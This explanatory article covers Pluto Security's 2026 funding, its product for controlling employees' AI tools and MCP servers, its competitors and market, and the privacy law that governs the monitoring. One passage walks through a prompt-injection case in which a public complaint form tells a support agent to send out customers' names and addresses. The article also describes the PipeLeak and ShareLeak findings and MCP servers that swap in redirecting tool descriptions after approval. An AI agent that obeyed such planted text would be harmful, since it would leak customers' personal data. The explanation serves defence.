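# Pluto Security's $42 million funding and the work of securing AI agents in companies

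## The company, the funding round and the terms used

Pluto Security is an Israeli-American cybersecurity startup. It sells software that lets companies see and control which AI tools their employees use, what they attach to those tools and what they build with them. On 13 October 2026 it announced a funding round of about $34 million, bringing the total raised since its founding in 2025 to roughly $42 million.

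Pluto Security raised the money in two rounds. TLV Partners, an Israeli venture capital firm, led the $8.5 million seed round (the first substantial outside money a startup takes), which included Ansa Capital. The American firm Jump Capital led the $34 million Series A, the larger round that usually follows once a startup has something to sell. Skinos Ventures, which belongs to the Israeli security entrepreneur Shlomo Kramer, and AlphaDrive Ventures also took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cybersecurity company Pluto Security raises $34 million*. Webrazzi's *Siber güvenlik girişimi Pluto, toplamda 42,5 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026), a report on a Turkish technology site, gives the total as $42.5 million, which most outlets round down to $42 million. About a fifth of that total is older money, as Startupim's *Pluto Security*, an entry in a startup directory, dates both the founding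 and the first funding to August 2025.

Several individuals also invested. The Jerusalem Post names the entrepreneurs Ariel Maislos, Yevgeny Dibrov, Nadir Izrael, Sharin Fisher Dibrov and Slavik Markovich, and the investors Assaf Ezra and Idan Tendler. Yevgeny Dibrov and Izrael co-founded Armis, a security company whose product tracks the devices on a corporate network, which is similar to the first thing Pluto has to do for a customer. Such backing is some evidence of the founders' standing in Israeli cybersecurity, but weaker evidence about the product, because at least the seed investors committed their money months before Pluto began selling anything.

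Shahar Bahat (chief executive), Tal Ofer Regev (chief product officer) and Gil Maman (chief technology officer) founded the company. Pluto Security's *About us* describes the founding team collectively as people from Unit 8200, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, where many founders of Israeli security companies began, and Palo Alto Networks is one of the largest security vendors. Pluto also lists accelerator programmes run by Amazon's cloud division AWS, the security company CrowdStrike and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Bahat is in the eighteenth batch of founders at ICON, another accelerator. The company intends to spend the new money on product development, research and expansion in the United States.

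### What "emerging from stealth" meant

A startup in stealth does not announce its funding or customers, and sometimes does not reveal what it is making, usually so that competitors learn of it late. Coverage of the October announcement described Pluto as emerging from stealth. The Israeli news site Walla (וואלה) used a headline, translated here, about the company coming "out of the shadows" (*חברת הסייבר פלוטו סקיוריטי יוצאת מהצללים עם גיוס של 34 מיליון דולר*, 2026), and The Jerusalem Post wrote that Pluto was unveiling itself to the public for the first time.

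That is true of the Series A and its investors, but hardly of the company. Under30CEO's *Shadow AI Risk*, which relays the figures TechCrunch reported at the launch, states that Pluto had been selling its product since April 2026. On 15 April, Pluto published research on MCPwn, a flaw in software that connects AI agents to a web server, and warned that attackers were already exploiting it. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard rating of how severe a software flaw is. On 4 June, the company published a post on a way to run hostile code through Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for AI models. On 12 August, it published an analysis of a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code, built to survive a reinstallation of Windows. Pluto published all of this research on its public website under its own name.

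Pluto's most visible public appearance was in Las Vegas in the first week of August, around Black Hat, a large annual security conference. Pluto Security's *Pluto is coming to Vegas!* offered private half-hour briefings at the conference hotel from 2 to 6 August. Pluto also co-hosted a cocktail event there with its seed investor TLV Partners, among others, and advertised its researchers' appearances at the neighbouring events BSides Las Vegas and DEF CON. The invitations went to chief information security officers (CISOs), who decide on such purchases. Potential customers could therefore have known about Pluto well before October, and Startupim already had an entry for it in June.

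The new information in October was the size of the Series A, its backers and some business figures. There was also a party with a 1990s theme and a performance by the Israeli singer Roni Superstar. Bahat said the theme was chosen because most information security managers were born in that decade. The earlier record is more useful for assessing the company, because outsiders can check a published analysis of a software flaw but not a customer count.

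### Business figures that do not match

Accounts of the launch disagree on how large Pluto is. Some of the disagreement is only apparent.

| | Lower or more exact figure | Higher or looser figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | more than 30 (Under30CEO, relaying TechCrunch) | more than 40 |
| Staff | about 40 (The Jerusalem Post) | more than 50 |
| Annual recurring revenue | more than $2 million (Under30CEO, relaying TechCrunch) | "multi-million" |
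| Endpoints | none | 1 million |

Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company currently holds. "Multi-million" and "more than $2 million" can describe the same number, but the second is more useful because the first would also fit a business several times larger. That revenue is small compared with the $42 million raised. "More than 30" and "more than 40" customers could also both be true, but a company with more than 40 has no obvious reason to claim only "more than 30". More likely, the two counts date from different weeks, or one of them includes organisations still trying out the product.

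Pluto names 14 customers on its website, including the car rental company SIXT, the travel site Agoda, the database company Redis and the games company Playtika. The four that Under30CEO mentions (Oscar Health, Workato, Sixt and AlphaSense) are all on that list. Sixteen or more customers therefore remain anonymous, which is normal in security, where many buyers prefer not to disclose what protects them. A logo on a website is also weak evidence by itself, since the contract could cover the whole workforce or one department.

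The staff figures, about 40 and more than 50, are harder to reconcile. They can't both be right for the same day and the same definition of staff, but both could be accurate if the company was hiring quickly or if only one count included contractors. Startupim's entry, last updated in June 2026, gave a headcount of one, which shows how out of date startup directories can be.

The claim of 1 million endpoints calls for the most caution. An endpoint is a computer or other device that an employee works on. Spread over 30 to 40 customers, 1 million endpoints would average between 25,000 and 33,000 per customer, which only very large employers could have. One or two enormous customers could account for the total, or Pluto could be counting generously, for example by including devices from trials. Until Pluto explains what it counts, readers can't use the number to tell how many computers its product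 protects.

### What the product does

Pluto's software shows a company's security team which AI tools employees use, which components and services are attached to those tools, and which applications, agents and automations employees build with them. It rates the risk of what it finds and can block a dangerous action while leaving the tool usable. In an example from The Jerusalem Post, an app built by an employee keeps running after Pluto cuts off its access to sensitive information. The software connects to the customer's existing endpoint security systems and gathers data on prompts, commands and permissions, according to SC World, a trade publication summarising TechCrunch's report. Pluto also runs Plutonium, a free public catalogue where anyone can look up an add-on's risk. The catalogue grew out of two earlier ones, one for Anthropic's products and one for Microsoft's, according to Pluto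 Security's *Introducing Plutonium*. SC World describes it as a key source of sales leads.

Nearly all of these descriptions of the product's purpose come from Pluto, and they have changed over time. In its ICON profile, Pluto called itself the "first AI Workspace Security Platform" and emphasized AI builders, tools such as Lovable and Bolt that turn a written request into a working app. By August it was emphasizing endpoints, and its website now describes coverage of "tools, supply chain, artifacts and runtime". A buyer comparing an older description with a current one may be reading about rather different products.

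Pluto promised its Las Vegas audience control of AI use "agentlessly", and the ICON profile uses the phrase "fully agentless". Both draw on an older security meaning of "agent", a small monitoring program that the security team puts on every computer, and don't refer to AI agents. An agentless product uses systems that are already there instead. Here that mostly means the device management software that IT departments use to manage employees' laptops. From here on, "agent" always means an AI agent.

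### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a support manager at a retail company has an AI assistant on her work laptop, which is the endpoint. So far she has used the assistant to draft emails, and the worst it can do is write a bad one. She spends much of her day in the company's ticketing system, where every customer complaint is a ticket, and she wants the assistant to work there directly.

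To do this, she adds an MCP (Model Context Protocol) server. Anthropic introduced the MCP standard in 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connection for every pairing of AI tool and data source. An MCP server is a program, often a small one, that connects the assistant to the ticketing system. Despite its name, it need not be a machine in a data centre and may well run on her own laptop. Setup can take a few minutes and doesn't require anyone from the security department. She picks the server from a menu or pastes some lines into a settings file, then logs in to the ticketing system or supplies an access key.

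When the assistant starts, its software gets a list of operations from the MCP server, such as "search tickets", "read ticket", "send reply" and "close ticket", each with a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The AI model receives this list along with whatever the manager types. If she asks it to find this week's complaints about late parcels and send each customer the standard apology, the model writes a request to search for those complaints. The assistant's software passes the request to the server, which carries it out in the ticketing system using the manager's login. The model then receives the text of the tickets and uses it to choose the next operation. This repeats until the job is done.

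The assistant has now become an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The laptop is still running the same approved application, and the ticketing system records ordinary requests from an employee who is entitled to make them. But the agent can now do what her account can do, including things she never had in mind, such as reading tickets from other departments if her account allows it. *Bloom Security lands $20 million seed as AI rewrites what runs on*, a July 2026 article in The Next Web about a competitor of Pluto's, says of the employee's device that "almost none of the security stack guarding it" was designed for this. Companies that sell the missing security tools benefit from that view, but the example does show the difficulty, because a tool that looks for unfamiliar programs or stolen passwords would find neither here.

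An add-on is any third-party component that extends an AI tool. MCP servers, browser extensions, code editor plugins and skills are all add-ons. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The manager might download a skill for handling refunds, made up of a text file that lists the steps and a short script that calculates the amount. Skills aren't harmful in themselves, but the agent treats the instructions as guidance to follow, and the script runs as a program on her laptop. She therefore trusts the skill's author about as much as she would trust the author of any other software she installs, and she can install the skill without reading it.

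Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a stranger could use the retailer's public complaint form to complain about a late parcel, then add an instruction to look up the last ten refunds and include the customers' names and addresses in the reply. A human clerk would find this odd. But the model receives the manager's request and the stranger's message as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks the first as an order and the second as material to work on. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which helps but isn't dependable. If the training fails here, the agent looks up the refunds and sends the customers' details in the reply.

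Every component in this attack worked as its makers intended. The MCP server was genuine, the manager's login was valid, and the stranger never touched her laptop. The attack was possible because the agent could both read something the stranger wanted and write to a place the stranger would see. Without either permission, the same message would do much less damage. If the agent had been allowed to search tickets but had to ask the manager before each reply, she would have had a chance to notice.

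Researchers have found flaws of this type in mainstream products. Capsule Security, another startup in Pluto's field, published two of them in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). PipeLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and closely resembles the ticketing example: the hostile text arrived through a form for prospective customers, which an outsider can fill in, and changed what the agent did next. ShareLeak was in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Capsule released both findings on the day it announced its funding and had an obvious interest in their sounding serious. ShareLeak has support from outside the company, including a patch and an entry in the public register of software flaws, CVE-2026-21520. Both findings show that the attack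 is possible in widely sold software, but not how often criminals use it.

The manager's setup could go wrong in other ways. The MCP server she picked might be a counterfeit that sends its author a copy of every ticket. A genuine server might contain a programming error that lets other people on the network give it commands, as in the MCPwn case. Even without an attacker, the agent might misread a vague request and close two hundred tickets that should have stayed open. Each of these problems calls for a different defence. Checking the server before installation could catch the counterfeit, but it would not stop the stranger's message, which arrives weeks later through a server that passed every check.

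Finally, the manager might ask an AI builder for a web page that shows the week's complaints by region, and send the link to her colleagues. That page is an employee-built app, which is software that staff make with AI tools outside the company's normal development process. It may hold customers' names and stay online after she has forgotten it. Strangers may be able to open it, depending on a setting she may never have checked.

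## Revenue, competitors and the case for the investment

Companies pay Pluto to deal with problems like the support manager's, but its revenue is still small. In October 2026 Pluto reported more than $2 million in annual recurring revenue from more than 30 customers.

### What the revenue figures imply

Dividing $2 million by 30 customers gives about $67,000 per customer per year, but both figures are minimums, so the true average could be higher or lower. Assuming that Pluto would have said "more than $3 million" if it could, and that it has between 31 and 40 customers, the average is between $50,000 and $97,000. That looks more like real purchasing than paid experiments, although two or three large contracts could still make up most of the total.

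The same revenue adds to the doubts about the claim of 1 million endpoints. If all of them belonged to paying customers, the price would be $2 to $3 a year per computer, which is very cheap for corporate security software.

Total funding of $42 million is about 21 times recurring revenue. The revenue figure is a minimum, so the ratio is at most about 21, and with revenue of $3 million it would be 14. The high ratio mostly reflects Pluto's age. If the company started selling in April 2026, as Under30CEO states, it built that revenue in about six months. Another six months at the same pace would double the revenue and halve the ratio.

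Pluto still depends on its investors' money. If each of its roughly 40 employees costs $200,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, staff alone cost $8 million a year, and revenue covers about a quarter of that. The Series A could cover the remaining $6 million a year for more than five years, so Pluto presumably plans to hire quickly.

Pluto has not published a valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, so outsiders can't tell what share Jump Capital and the others received for their $34 million. The best available guide is Geordie AI, a London startup that also oversees AI agents. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, reported a valuation of about $180 million including the new money, calculated from British company filings. Geordie's new investors therefore bought about a sixth of the company. If Pluto's investors also bought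 a sixth, Pluto would be worth about $204 million, or roughly 100 times its recurring revenue. The true figure could be well above or below that, but the estimate is a reasonable one to test the investment against.

### The investors' reasons

Rona Segev, managing partner of TLV Partners, told The Jerusalem Post that Pluto's growth rate "shows how much it addresses a real need". She also argued that security teams have to step in when a risk arises, but without blocking innovation. Her firm owns part of Pluto, so her praise is weak evidence. Her focus on growth is still reasonable, because reaching $2 million in six months is the strongest figure Pluto has made public.

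Bahat, the chief executive, also says that 70% of the company's potential sales are inbound, meaning that the customer made the first contact, according to Under30CEO. This can reduce costs, because a company that has to find its own customers pays salespeople to approach hundreds of security chiefs, most of whom say no. That expense can easily use up the first year's revenue from a $67,000 contract.

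Under30CEO takes the 70% inbound share as a sign that buyers already feel the problem. That may be right, but a young company with few salespeople to approach buyers will have a high inbound share even if demand is modest. The figure also counts conversations, not signed contracts. It would help to know what proportion of inbound enquiries end in a purchase, and how that compares with the other 30%.

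Some of the enquiries come from things Pluto gives away. SC World's *New AI security startup Pluto raises $42 million to address enterprise risks* describes Plutonium, the free catalogue of add-ons, as a source of leads and customer feedback. For example, a security analyst might use the catalogue to look up an unfamiliar skill that someone in finance has installed. The analyst can't do this by hand for every add-on on thousands of laptops, but Pluto's paid product offers to do it. Pluto's published research can also bring in enquiries, since a company that learns of a flaw from Pluto may well ask Pluto whether it is exposed.

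Bahat calls the link between product, research and community a central part of the company's growth. Free tools may bring Pluto customers at little cost, but they won't keep competitors away, because competitors can release them too. Help Net Security reported that Capsule, which published the Salesforce and Microsoft findings, also released a free open-source tool called ClawGuard.

### Companies selling similar products

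Evoke Security offers nearly the same functions as Pluto. In a February 2026 press release, two months before Pluto began selling, Evoke promised to find every agent, skill and MCP server in a company, identify malicious add-ons and agents with excessive permissions, and block risky behaviour as it happens (Evoke Security, 2026). Evoke also won a place in a 2026 accelerator run by CrowdStrike, AWS and NVIDIA. Pluto lists the same three companies' accelerator programmes among its credentials, so membership does little to set it apart.

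Bloom Security is another close match. Its product covers AI agents, browser extensions and MCP servers on employees' devices. Dozens of large American and European companies already use it, according to The Next Web, which would make Bloom about as large as Pluto or larger.

Geordie is close in size too, with 37 employees and about 30 customer environments in May. It shares a customer with Pluto, the financial data company AlphaSense, where Geordie says it covers tens of thousands of agents. AlphaSense may use Geordie for agents it runs centrally and Pluto for tools on employees' computers. Or it may be comparing the two, in which case one could lose the contract. Anyone judging Pluto would learn more from calling AlphaSense than from seeing its logo among Pluto's customers.

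Other competitors come from neighbouring parts of the security business and often have more money. Zenity sells security and governance for AI agents and announced the largest funding round in the table below (Zenity, 2026). Ent Security, founded by the team behind RiskIQ and Microsoft Security Copilot, aims to prevent attacks on employees' devices (Dina, 2026, *Ent Security raises $100M to bring prevention back to cyber*). JetStream Security's founders are veterans of the security companies CrowdStrike and SentinelOne and the data company Cohesity (Fortune, 2026).

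Bold Security monitors what employees and AI tools do on company computers. Ynetnews' *Bold Security emerges from stealth with $40 million funding round* names Shutterfly and Tekion among its customers, and Parsers VC's *Bold Security Secures $40 Million, Revolutionizing AI Endpoint Defense* dates the round to 13 March 2026. Tenet Security, the subject of CTech's *Tenet raises $6 million in Seed funding*, focuses on agents that companies already use.

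| Company | Date | Amount | Stage | Product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 3 August 2026 | $125 million | Series C | security and governance for AI agents | Zenity |
| Ent | 16 June 2026 | $100 million | seed | attack prevention on employees' devices | Dina |
| Bold | 13 March 2026 | $40 million | not stated | detection of risky behaviour on employees' devices | Ynetnews, Parsers VC |
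| **Pluto** | 13 October 2026 | $34 million | Series A | control of AI tools, add-ons and employee-built apps | The Jerusalem Post |
| JetStream | 3 March 2026 | $34 million | seed | governance of AI agents and custom models | Fortune |
| Geordie | 28 May 2026 | $30 million | Series A | discovery and oversight of AI agents | Kahn |
| Bloom | 30 July 2026 | $20 million | seed | control of all software on employees' devices | The Next Web |
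| Capsule | 15 April 2026 | $7 million | seed | blocking of unsafe agent actions | Help Net Security |
| Tenet | not stated | $6 million | seed | protection of agents in use | CTech |
| Evoke | 24 February 2026 | $4 million | pre-seed | inventory and control of agents and add-ons | Evoke Security |

Pluto's round is large by these standards, but it doesn't stand out. JetStream raised the same amount in its first round, and Ent's seed round was more than twice everything Pluto has raised. In this market, a round's name is a poor guide to its size. Funding also doesn't track the number of functions a company offers, since Evoke promised much of what Pluto does with $4 million in funding.

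Some investors have backed more than one of these companies. Crosspoint Capital invested in both Evoke and Geordie, and Ten Eleven Ventures in both Geordie and Bloom. The products differ enough for a fund to defend this, and backing several companies makes sense for an investor who expects the market to grow but doesn't know which of them will win. This is a reason for outsiders to read a funding round as a bet on the market at least as much as a judgment of the product.

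### How large the market might be

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases, expects spending on securing AI to grow 68.7% in 2027 to nearly $4.8 billion, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. It expects almost $7.7 billion in 2028, so annual growth would slow from 83% in 2026 to about 61% in 2028.

The forecast counts software that protects AI models, AI applications and a company's use of AI. Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture* explains that it excludes security products that merely use AI to detect ordinary attacks. The exclusion helps because nearly every security company now advertises AI, and a looser definition could have produced a far bigger number.

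Even so, most of the $4.8 billion is out of Pluto's reach. Its best fit is AI usage control, the category for products that govern how employees use AI. Gartner puts this category at $433 million in 2026 and $749 million in 2027, a rise of 73% and the fastest growth of any category. Pluto could also win some business in the other named categories, which are AI application security, AI governance platforms and AI gateways (checkpoints for traffic between a company and AI models). Gartner labels almost half of the forecast, about $2.3 billion, "Other Securing AI".

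Pluto's $2 million is less than half a percent of what Gartner expects customers to spend on AI usage control in 2026. That leaves plenty of room to grow, but Pluto has many competitors. The nine in the table raised $366 million in the rounds listed, not far short of Gartner's forecast for the whole category. Some of them will also sell into other categories, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that investors are paying for sales several years away, and that not all of these companies can win them.

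### What buyers have paid for similar companies

Jump Capital made a similar investment before when it led the $18 million Series A of Prompt Security, a startup that protected employees from risky AI applications. In Prompt Security's announcement of that round, Jump partner Saurabh Sharma called the startup's field one of the fastest-growing in security. SentinelOne, a much larger security company, agreed to buy Prompt Security in August 2025 and completed the purchase a month later.

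Reports differ on how much SentinelOne paid for Prompt Security. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited an estimate of $250 million to $300 million from the Israeli newspaper Globes, more than ten times what the startup had raised. SentinelOne's later filing with the American securities regulator gave about $180 million in cash and shares, according to Investing.com's *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025), and Reuters' *SentinelOne Inc. Completes $180 Million Prompt Security Acquisition with Cash and Stock* (2025) gave the same amount. The filing is more reliable than the estimate, and by its figure SentinelOne paid at least six times what investors had put in.

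Koi, which Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy in February 2026, had a product more like Pluto's. It covers agents, plugins and scripts on employees' computers. CTech's *We identified this new threat vector early* put the deal at $400 million, but Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised Palo Alto Networks, gives $300 million in cash and replacement awards. Replacement awards are normally new share grants for employees who held shares or options in the company being bought, so Koi's investors would have received less than $300 million. Koi had raised $48 million, according to Yahoo Finance's *Palo Alto Networks in talks to acquire Koi Security for $400m*, so the $300 million price was about six times what it had raised.

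In both deals, the press figure was at least a third higher than the one from the documents or the lawyers. If a rumoured price for Pluto ever appears, it may also be too high.

The figure of six times the money raised is an average across all investors, and those who came last paid the most for their shares. At the illustrative valuation of $204 million, the Series A investors would own a sixth of Pluto. If the company sold for $180 million, as Prompt Security did, their share would be worth $30 million, less than the $34 million they put in. Venture investors usually negotiate the right to get their money back before the founders are paid, which would reduce that loss. At Koi's $300 million, their share would be worth $50 million, a gain of about half. The seed investors could do much better, since they presumably bought at a far lower price.

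Venture funds lose money on many of their investments, so they look for companies that might return ten times what they invest. Starting from a valuation of $204 million, Pluto would have to be worth about $2 billion. In September 2025 SentinelOne's market value was $6.25 billion, about six times its recurring revenue of $1 billion. At that multiple, Pluto would need revenue of about $325 million a year. A faster-growing company would have a higher multiple, perhaps 20, but Pluto would still need about $100 million, fifty times its current revenue.

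### The case against

The purchases of Prompt Security and Koi also created stronger competitors. Palo Alto Networks plans to build Koi's technology into its existing products Prisma AIRS and Cortex XDR, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security*. A customer that already has those products could add control of AI agents by extending a contract. Pluto can lose the sale even if its product is better, because the customer would have to find an additional $67,000 in its budget, approve a new supplier and give that supplier access to sensitive data.

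Pluto also depends on some of the companies it may have to compete with. Its software gets part of its information from the endpoint security systems customers already run, which are made by large vendors such as SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. These vendors have reason to keep the connections open because customers want their tools to work together. But they have less reason than before to help a startup that sells the kind of technology they have just spent hundreds of millions of dollars to acquire.

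AI and business software companies are also adding oversight of agents. Kahn lists Microsoft's Agent 365, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and features in OpenAI's Frontier platform. Henry Comfort, Geordie's chief executive, argues that companies use agents from several suppliers and need an independent product to watch them all. This is a good argument against relying on Microsoft or OpenAI alone, and it applies to Pluto as much as to Geordie. It is weaker against Palo Alto Networks or SentinelOne, which can also claim to be independent of the companies that make AI models. Comfort says the main threat is that established vendors could use their "distribution advantage to great effect".

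Gartner is slightly more optimistic about startups. It expects major vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, while new companies crowd into AI usage control and application security. It also expects larger security companies to buy more of those startups. An acquisition is therefore a plausible way for Pluto's investors to get their money back, but two of the natural buyers have already made acquisitions, and the others can choose among Evoke, Bloom, Geordie and other startups.

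Pluto's revenue doesn't yet show whether customers will stay once their existing suppliers offer something similar. If the first customers signed one-year contracts when sales began in April 2026, those contracts will come up for renewal in April 2027.

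## Finding the AI tools on employees' computers

Pluto first builds an inventory of a customer's AI tools, add-ons and agents, recording who uses them and what they can access. Its other functions depend on this inventory, because a security team can't check or block a tool it doesn't know about. No single data source covers every tool, add-on and agent, so products of this kind combine several.

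### Where the data comes from

Suppose the support manager's employer wants to find the MCP server she attached to her assistant. The security team could start with the company's device management software. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, supplies a read-only script that this software can send to each laptop. The script searches files and installed applications, then reports each AI tool's name, version and location, and the contents of MCP settings files. It can't reach a personal computer the company doesn't manage, and it misses anything she installs after it runs.

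Endpoint security systems monitor computers for signs of an attack and log which programs start. Token Security, another vendor, searches the logs of CrowdStrike's system for code editors and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It then uses CrowdStrike's remote access to fetch the MCP settings files from the laptops where it finds them. Pluto also relies on systems the customer already has, so its inventory probably omits any laptop those systems don't cover.

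Some endpoint security vendors now find these tools themselves. Microsoft began in May with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers (Microsoft, 2026). By the end of June, according to Microsoft (2026), Microsoft Defender could find more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. Defender looks for a fixed list of supported agents, according to Microsoft's documentation, so it won't recognise a tool that Microsoft hasn't added.

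A search of running programs can find tools that nobody put on a list, but only if they are running at the time. A local MCP server usually starts and stops with the AI tool that uses it, so a scan may miss it when that tool is closed. Elastic's *Osquery Manager integration*, a set of ready-made queries for finding AI software, reports a running program only once, when it starts, so a dashboard that covers the last hour will omit a program that has been running all week. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine, so it has no process on the laptop to find.

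Settings files fill much of that gap, because they list remote servers and local servers that aren't running. In its product announcement *Now available*, Nightfall AI argues for reading these files directly because they include servers whose traffic never passes through a company's own network checkpoints. But some connections have no entry in a local file. For example, Claude Code can fetch connectors (ready-made links to other services) from the employee's online account, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Settings files can also contain access keys, so a product that copies whole files may copy the keys too. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP settings files in 2025, according to its *AI agents and MCP inventory*.

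An inventory can read the lists of extensions that browsers and code editors keep. Those lists don't show when an employee uses a chatbot in an ordinary browser tab, which requires no installation. Network records can show this because the laptop has to contact the chatbot's provider. However, a local MCP server can exchange messages with the assistant without using the network, and encryption often hides the content of traffic that leaves the laptop. Appel notes in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that Defender's network inspection doesn't support agents that use certificate pinning, where an app accepts only certificates its maker chose in advance.

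Agents that run entirely in the cloud may leave no trace on employees' laptops. Astrix Security, which sells a similar inventory, connects to platforms such as Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce to list the agents registered there. It also looks for the access keys and service accounts that unregistered agents use, according to Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* (2026). A company can do some of this by hand. Obsidian Security recommends listing the connections registered on each AI platform and then checking developers' computers, but considers the manual method practical only for a small, known set of servers.

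### Matching each tool to an owner, a version and data

The security team now has to work out what the line from the settings file means. Device management records show that the laptop belongs to the support manager. The launch command names a software package, and the copy on her disk shows which version she has. The access key belongs to an account in the ticketing system, and that account's permissions determine which tickets the agent can read.

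The last step, working out what an agent can reach, is the hardest. Microsoft estimates this from the permissions of the person running the agent, which works if the MCP server uses the manager's own login. If a colleague in IT lent her an administrator's key, the agent can reach far more than her account can. With a read-only key, it can do less. Elastic's queries don't attempt this step. They collect names, versions, locations and connections, but no credentials or file contents, so they can show that the server exists but not what its key gives access to.

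Products also differ in what they count as one item. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders is a single entry. StepSecurity's *MCP servers* describes an inventory with one row per server, even if several AI tools on the laptop use it. A product that counted every settings entry separately would report a larger number for the same laptop, so buyers can't rank products by how many items each one finds.

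### How many MCP servers Pluto found

In August 2026, Pluto Security published figures from its customers' computers. The median organisation had 288 distinct MCP servers, and the median endpoint had three. A server that 500 employees install counts only once towards the 288, but few security teams could review 288 servers by hand.

Pluto doesn't say how many organisations the medians are based on. Two months later it reported more than 30 customers, so the sample was probably a few dozen organisations at most, and possibly far fewer. These organisations had also chosen to buy or try a product for controlling AI tools, so they probably use more of these tools than the average company. Pluto also doesn't say whether the median of three covers all computers or only those with at least one MCP server. If it covers all computers, most employees have MCP servers, but otherwise it doesn't show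 how common they are.

The growth figures come from only four customer environments, where the number of distinct servers rose by 72% to 98% from May to August, a rate that doubles the number every three to four months. Pluto gives only the percentages, so some of the increase could come from connecting more computers or getting better at detection.

Pluto also reports that, of the endpoints with any MCP server, 14% had only local ones, 43% had only remote ones and 43% had both. Only a third of installations run as a process on the employee's computer. If these proportions hold elsewhere, a product that searches only running programs would miss about two-thirds of installations, which is a good reason to read settings files and account records as well.

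The nearest comparison is from another vendor, Cyberhaven, which reported in May 2026 that companies' adoption of AI apps on endpoints had grown 509% in a year, or about sixfold. Pluto's rate, if it lasted a year, would mean nine- to fifteenfold growth. The two companies measured different things and both sell products against unapproved AI, so their agreement is only modest evidence of rapid growth. Neither set of figures includes the share of tools that employees used without permission. Pluto states that most MCP servers were "installed once and never reviewed again", but gives no percentage. An independent survey would need to inspect computers at companies that hadn't sought a product to control unapproved AI, and compare the tools it found with those the companies had approved.

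### Do new tools arrive within two hours?

According to SC World, Bahat says that AI tools can appear inside companies within two hours of release, and that finance, marketing and legal departments are significant sources of risk. The report gives no example of a tool or a company.

It is easy to believe that this can happen. Suppose that one employee in 20,000 tries a popular new tool within two hours of its release. Among 100,000 employees, five would do so on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%. In a company of 1,000, that chance would be about 5%. Pluto could therefore see this regularly across its customers even if most of them had no such employee on most release days.

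Public evidence supports fast adoption, but over weeks rather than hours. Fortune reported that security researchers found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet within weeks, though that count doesn't separate companies from hobbyists. Bahat herself discussed a slower cycle in an interview for The CyberWire's *Building a Security Company for a Market That Changes Every Four Months*. To support the two-hour figure, Pluto would have to publish when a series of tools were released and when it first saw each one on employees' computers, including the tools that took a month to appear or never did.

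A scan that runs once a day could take almost a day to find a two-hour-old tool, and a product that recognises only listed tools will miss it until the vendor updates the list. General signs, such as a new entry in an MCP settings file or an unfamiliar program contacting an AI provider, can reveal a tool that nobody has listed yet.

### Why a list of approved names is not enough

Once a company has an inventory, it can draw up an allowlist of the MCP servers that employees may use. The simplest kind lists servers by name, and it offers almost no protection. Anthropic's documentation warns that users choose the name, so an employee can call any server "github". GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) likewise describes matching by name as a convenience. An older GitHub method also relied on names or IDs, and GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says employees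 can get around it by editing a settings file.

Both companies let administrators match a remote server's web address or a local server's exact launch command instead. In Claude Code, a command with even one extra argument no longer matches. Arguments often set what a server can reach, so an employee approved to give an agent access to one folder can't change the command to open the whole disk. The administrator also has to lock the list, because Claude Code by default combines the company's allowlist with any the employee has written.

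Even an exact command can start different software later. Many commands download a package and run it, and unless the command fixes a version, the employee may get the latest release. *MCP Registry Allowlist*, from the documentation for Amp, another coding agent, states that approval covers the package name and not a specific version. An approval from May can therefore cover code written in August. The inventory has to record that the code changed, while the checks on add-ons cover whether it is malicious.

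Remote servers are harder still, because their owners can change them without altering anything on the laptop. Pluto describes a server that presents harmless tool descriptions when the company approves it, then replaces them with instructions that redirect the agent. Pluto recommends storing a hash of each description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and reviewing any change before the agent uses the new text.

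Permissions can change too. If an administrator gives the support manager's account the right to issue refunds, her agent may gain that right as well. The MCP server, its launch command and its version stay the same, so someone would have to check the ticketing account again to find the change.

### What the law requires of the monitoring

Pluto gathers employees' prompts and commands as well as lists of their installed software, according to SC World. The software lists reveal fairly little about a person, but employees ask AI assistants about illnesses, disputes with their managers and work they don't understand. Pluto's home page, *Rule The AI*, lists the German companies SIXT and HRS and the French company Pennylane among the company's customers, but doesn't specify which data each of them collects.

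In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of the responsibility on the employer. Pluto Security's *Privacy Policy* (2026) follows that division by making the customer the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and Pluto the processor, which handles it on the customer's behalf. Under the policy, the customer is responsible for giving notice and obtaining any consent.

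Consent is rarely a sound legal basis at work, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. Most companies would have to rely on their legitimate interest in security instead. They would need to show that the monitoring is necessary, that less intrusive measures wouldn't be enough and that employees' interests don't outweigh the company's. They also have to tell employees what they collect and limit it to what the purpose requires. The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing, and European regulators treat systematic monitoring of employees as a typical example of such processing.

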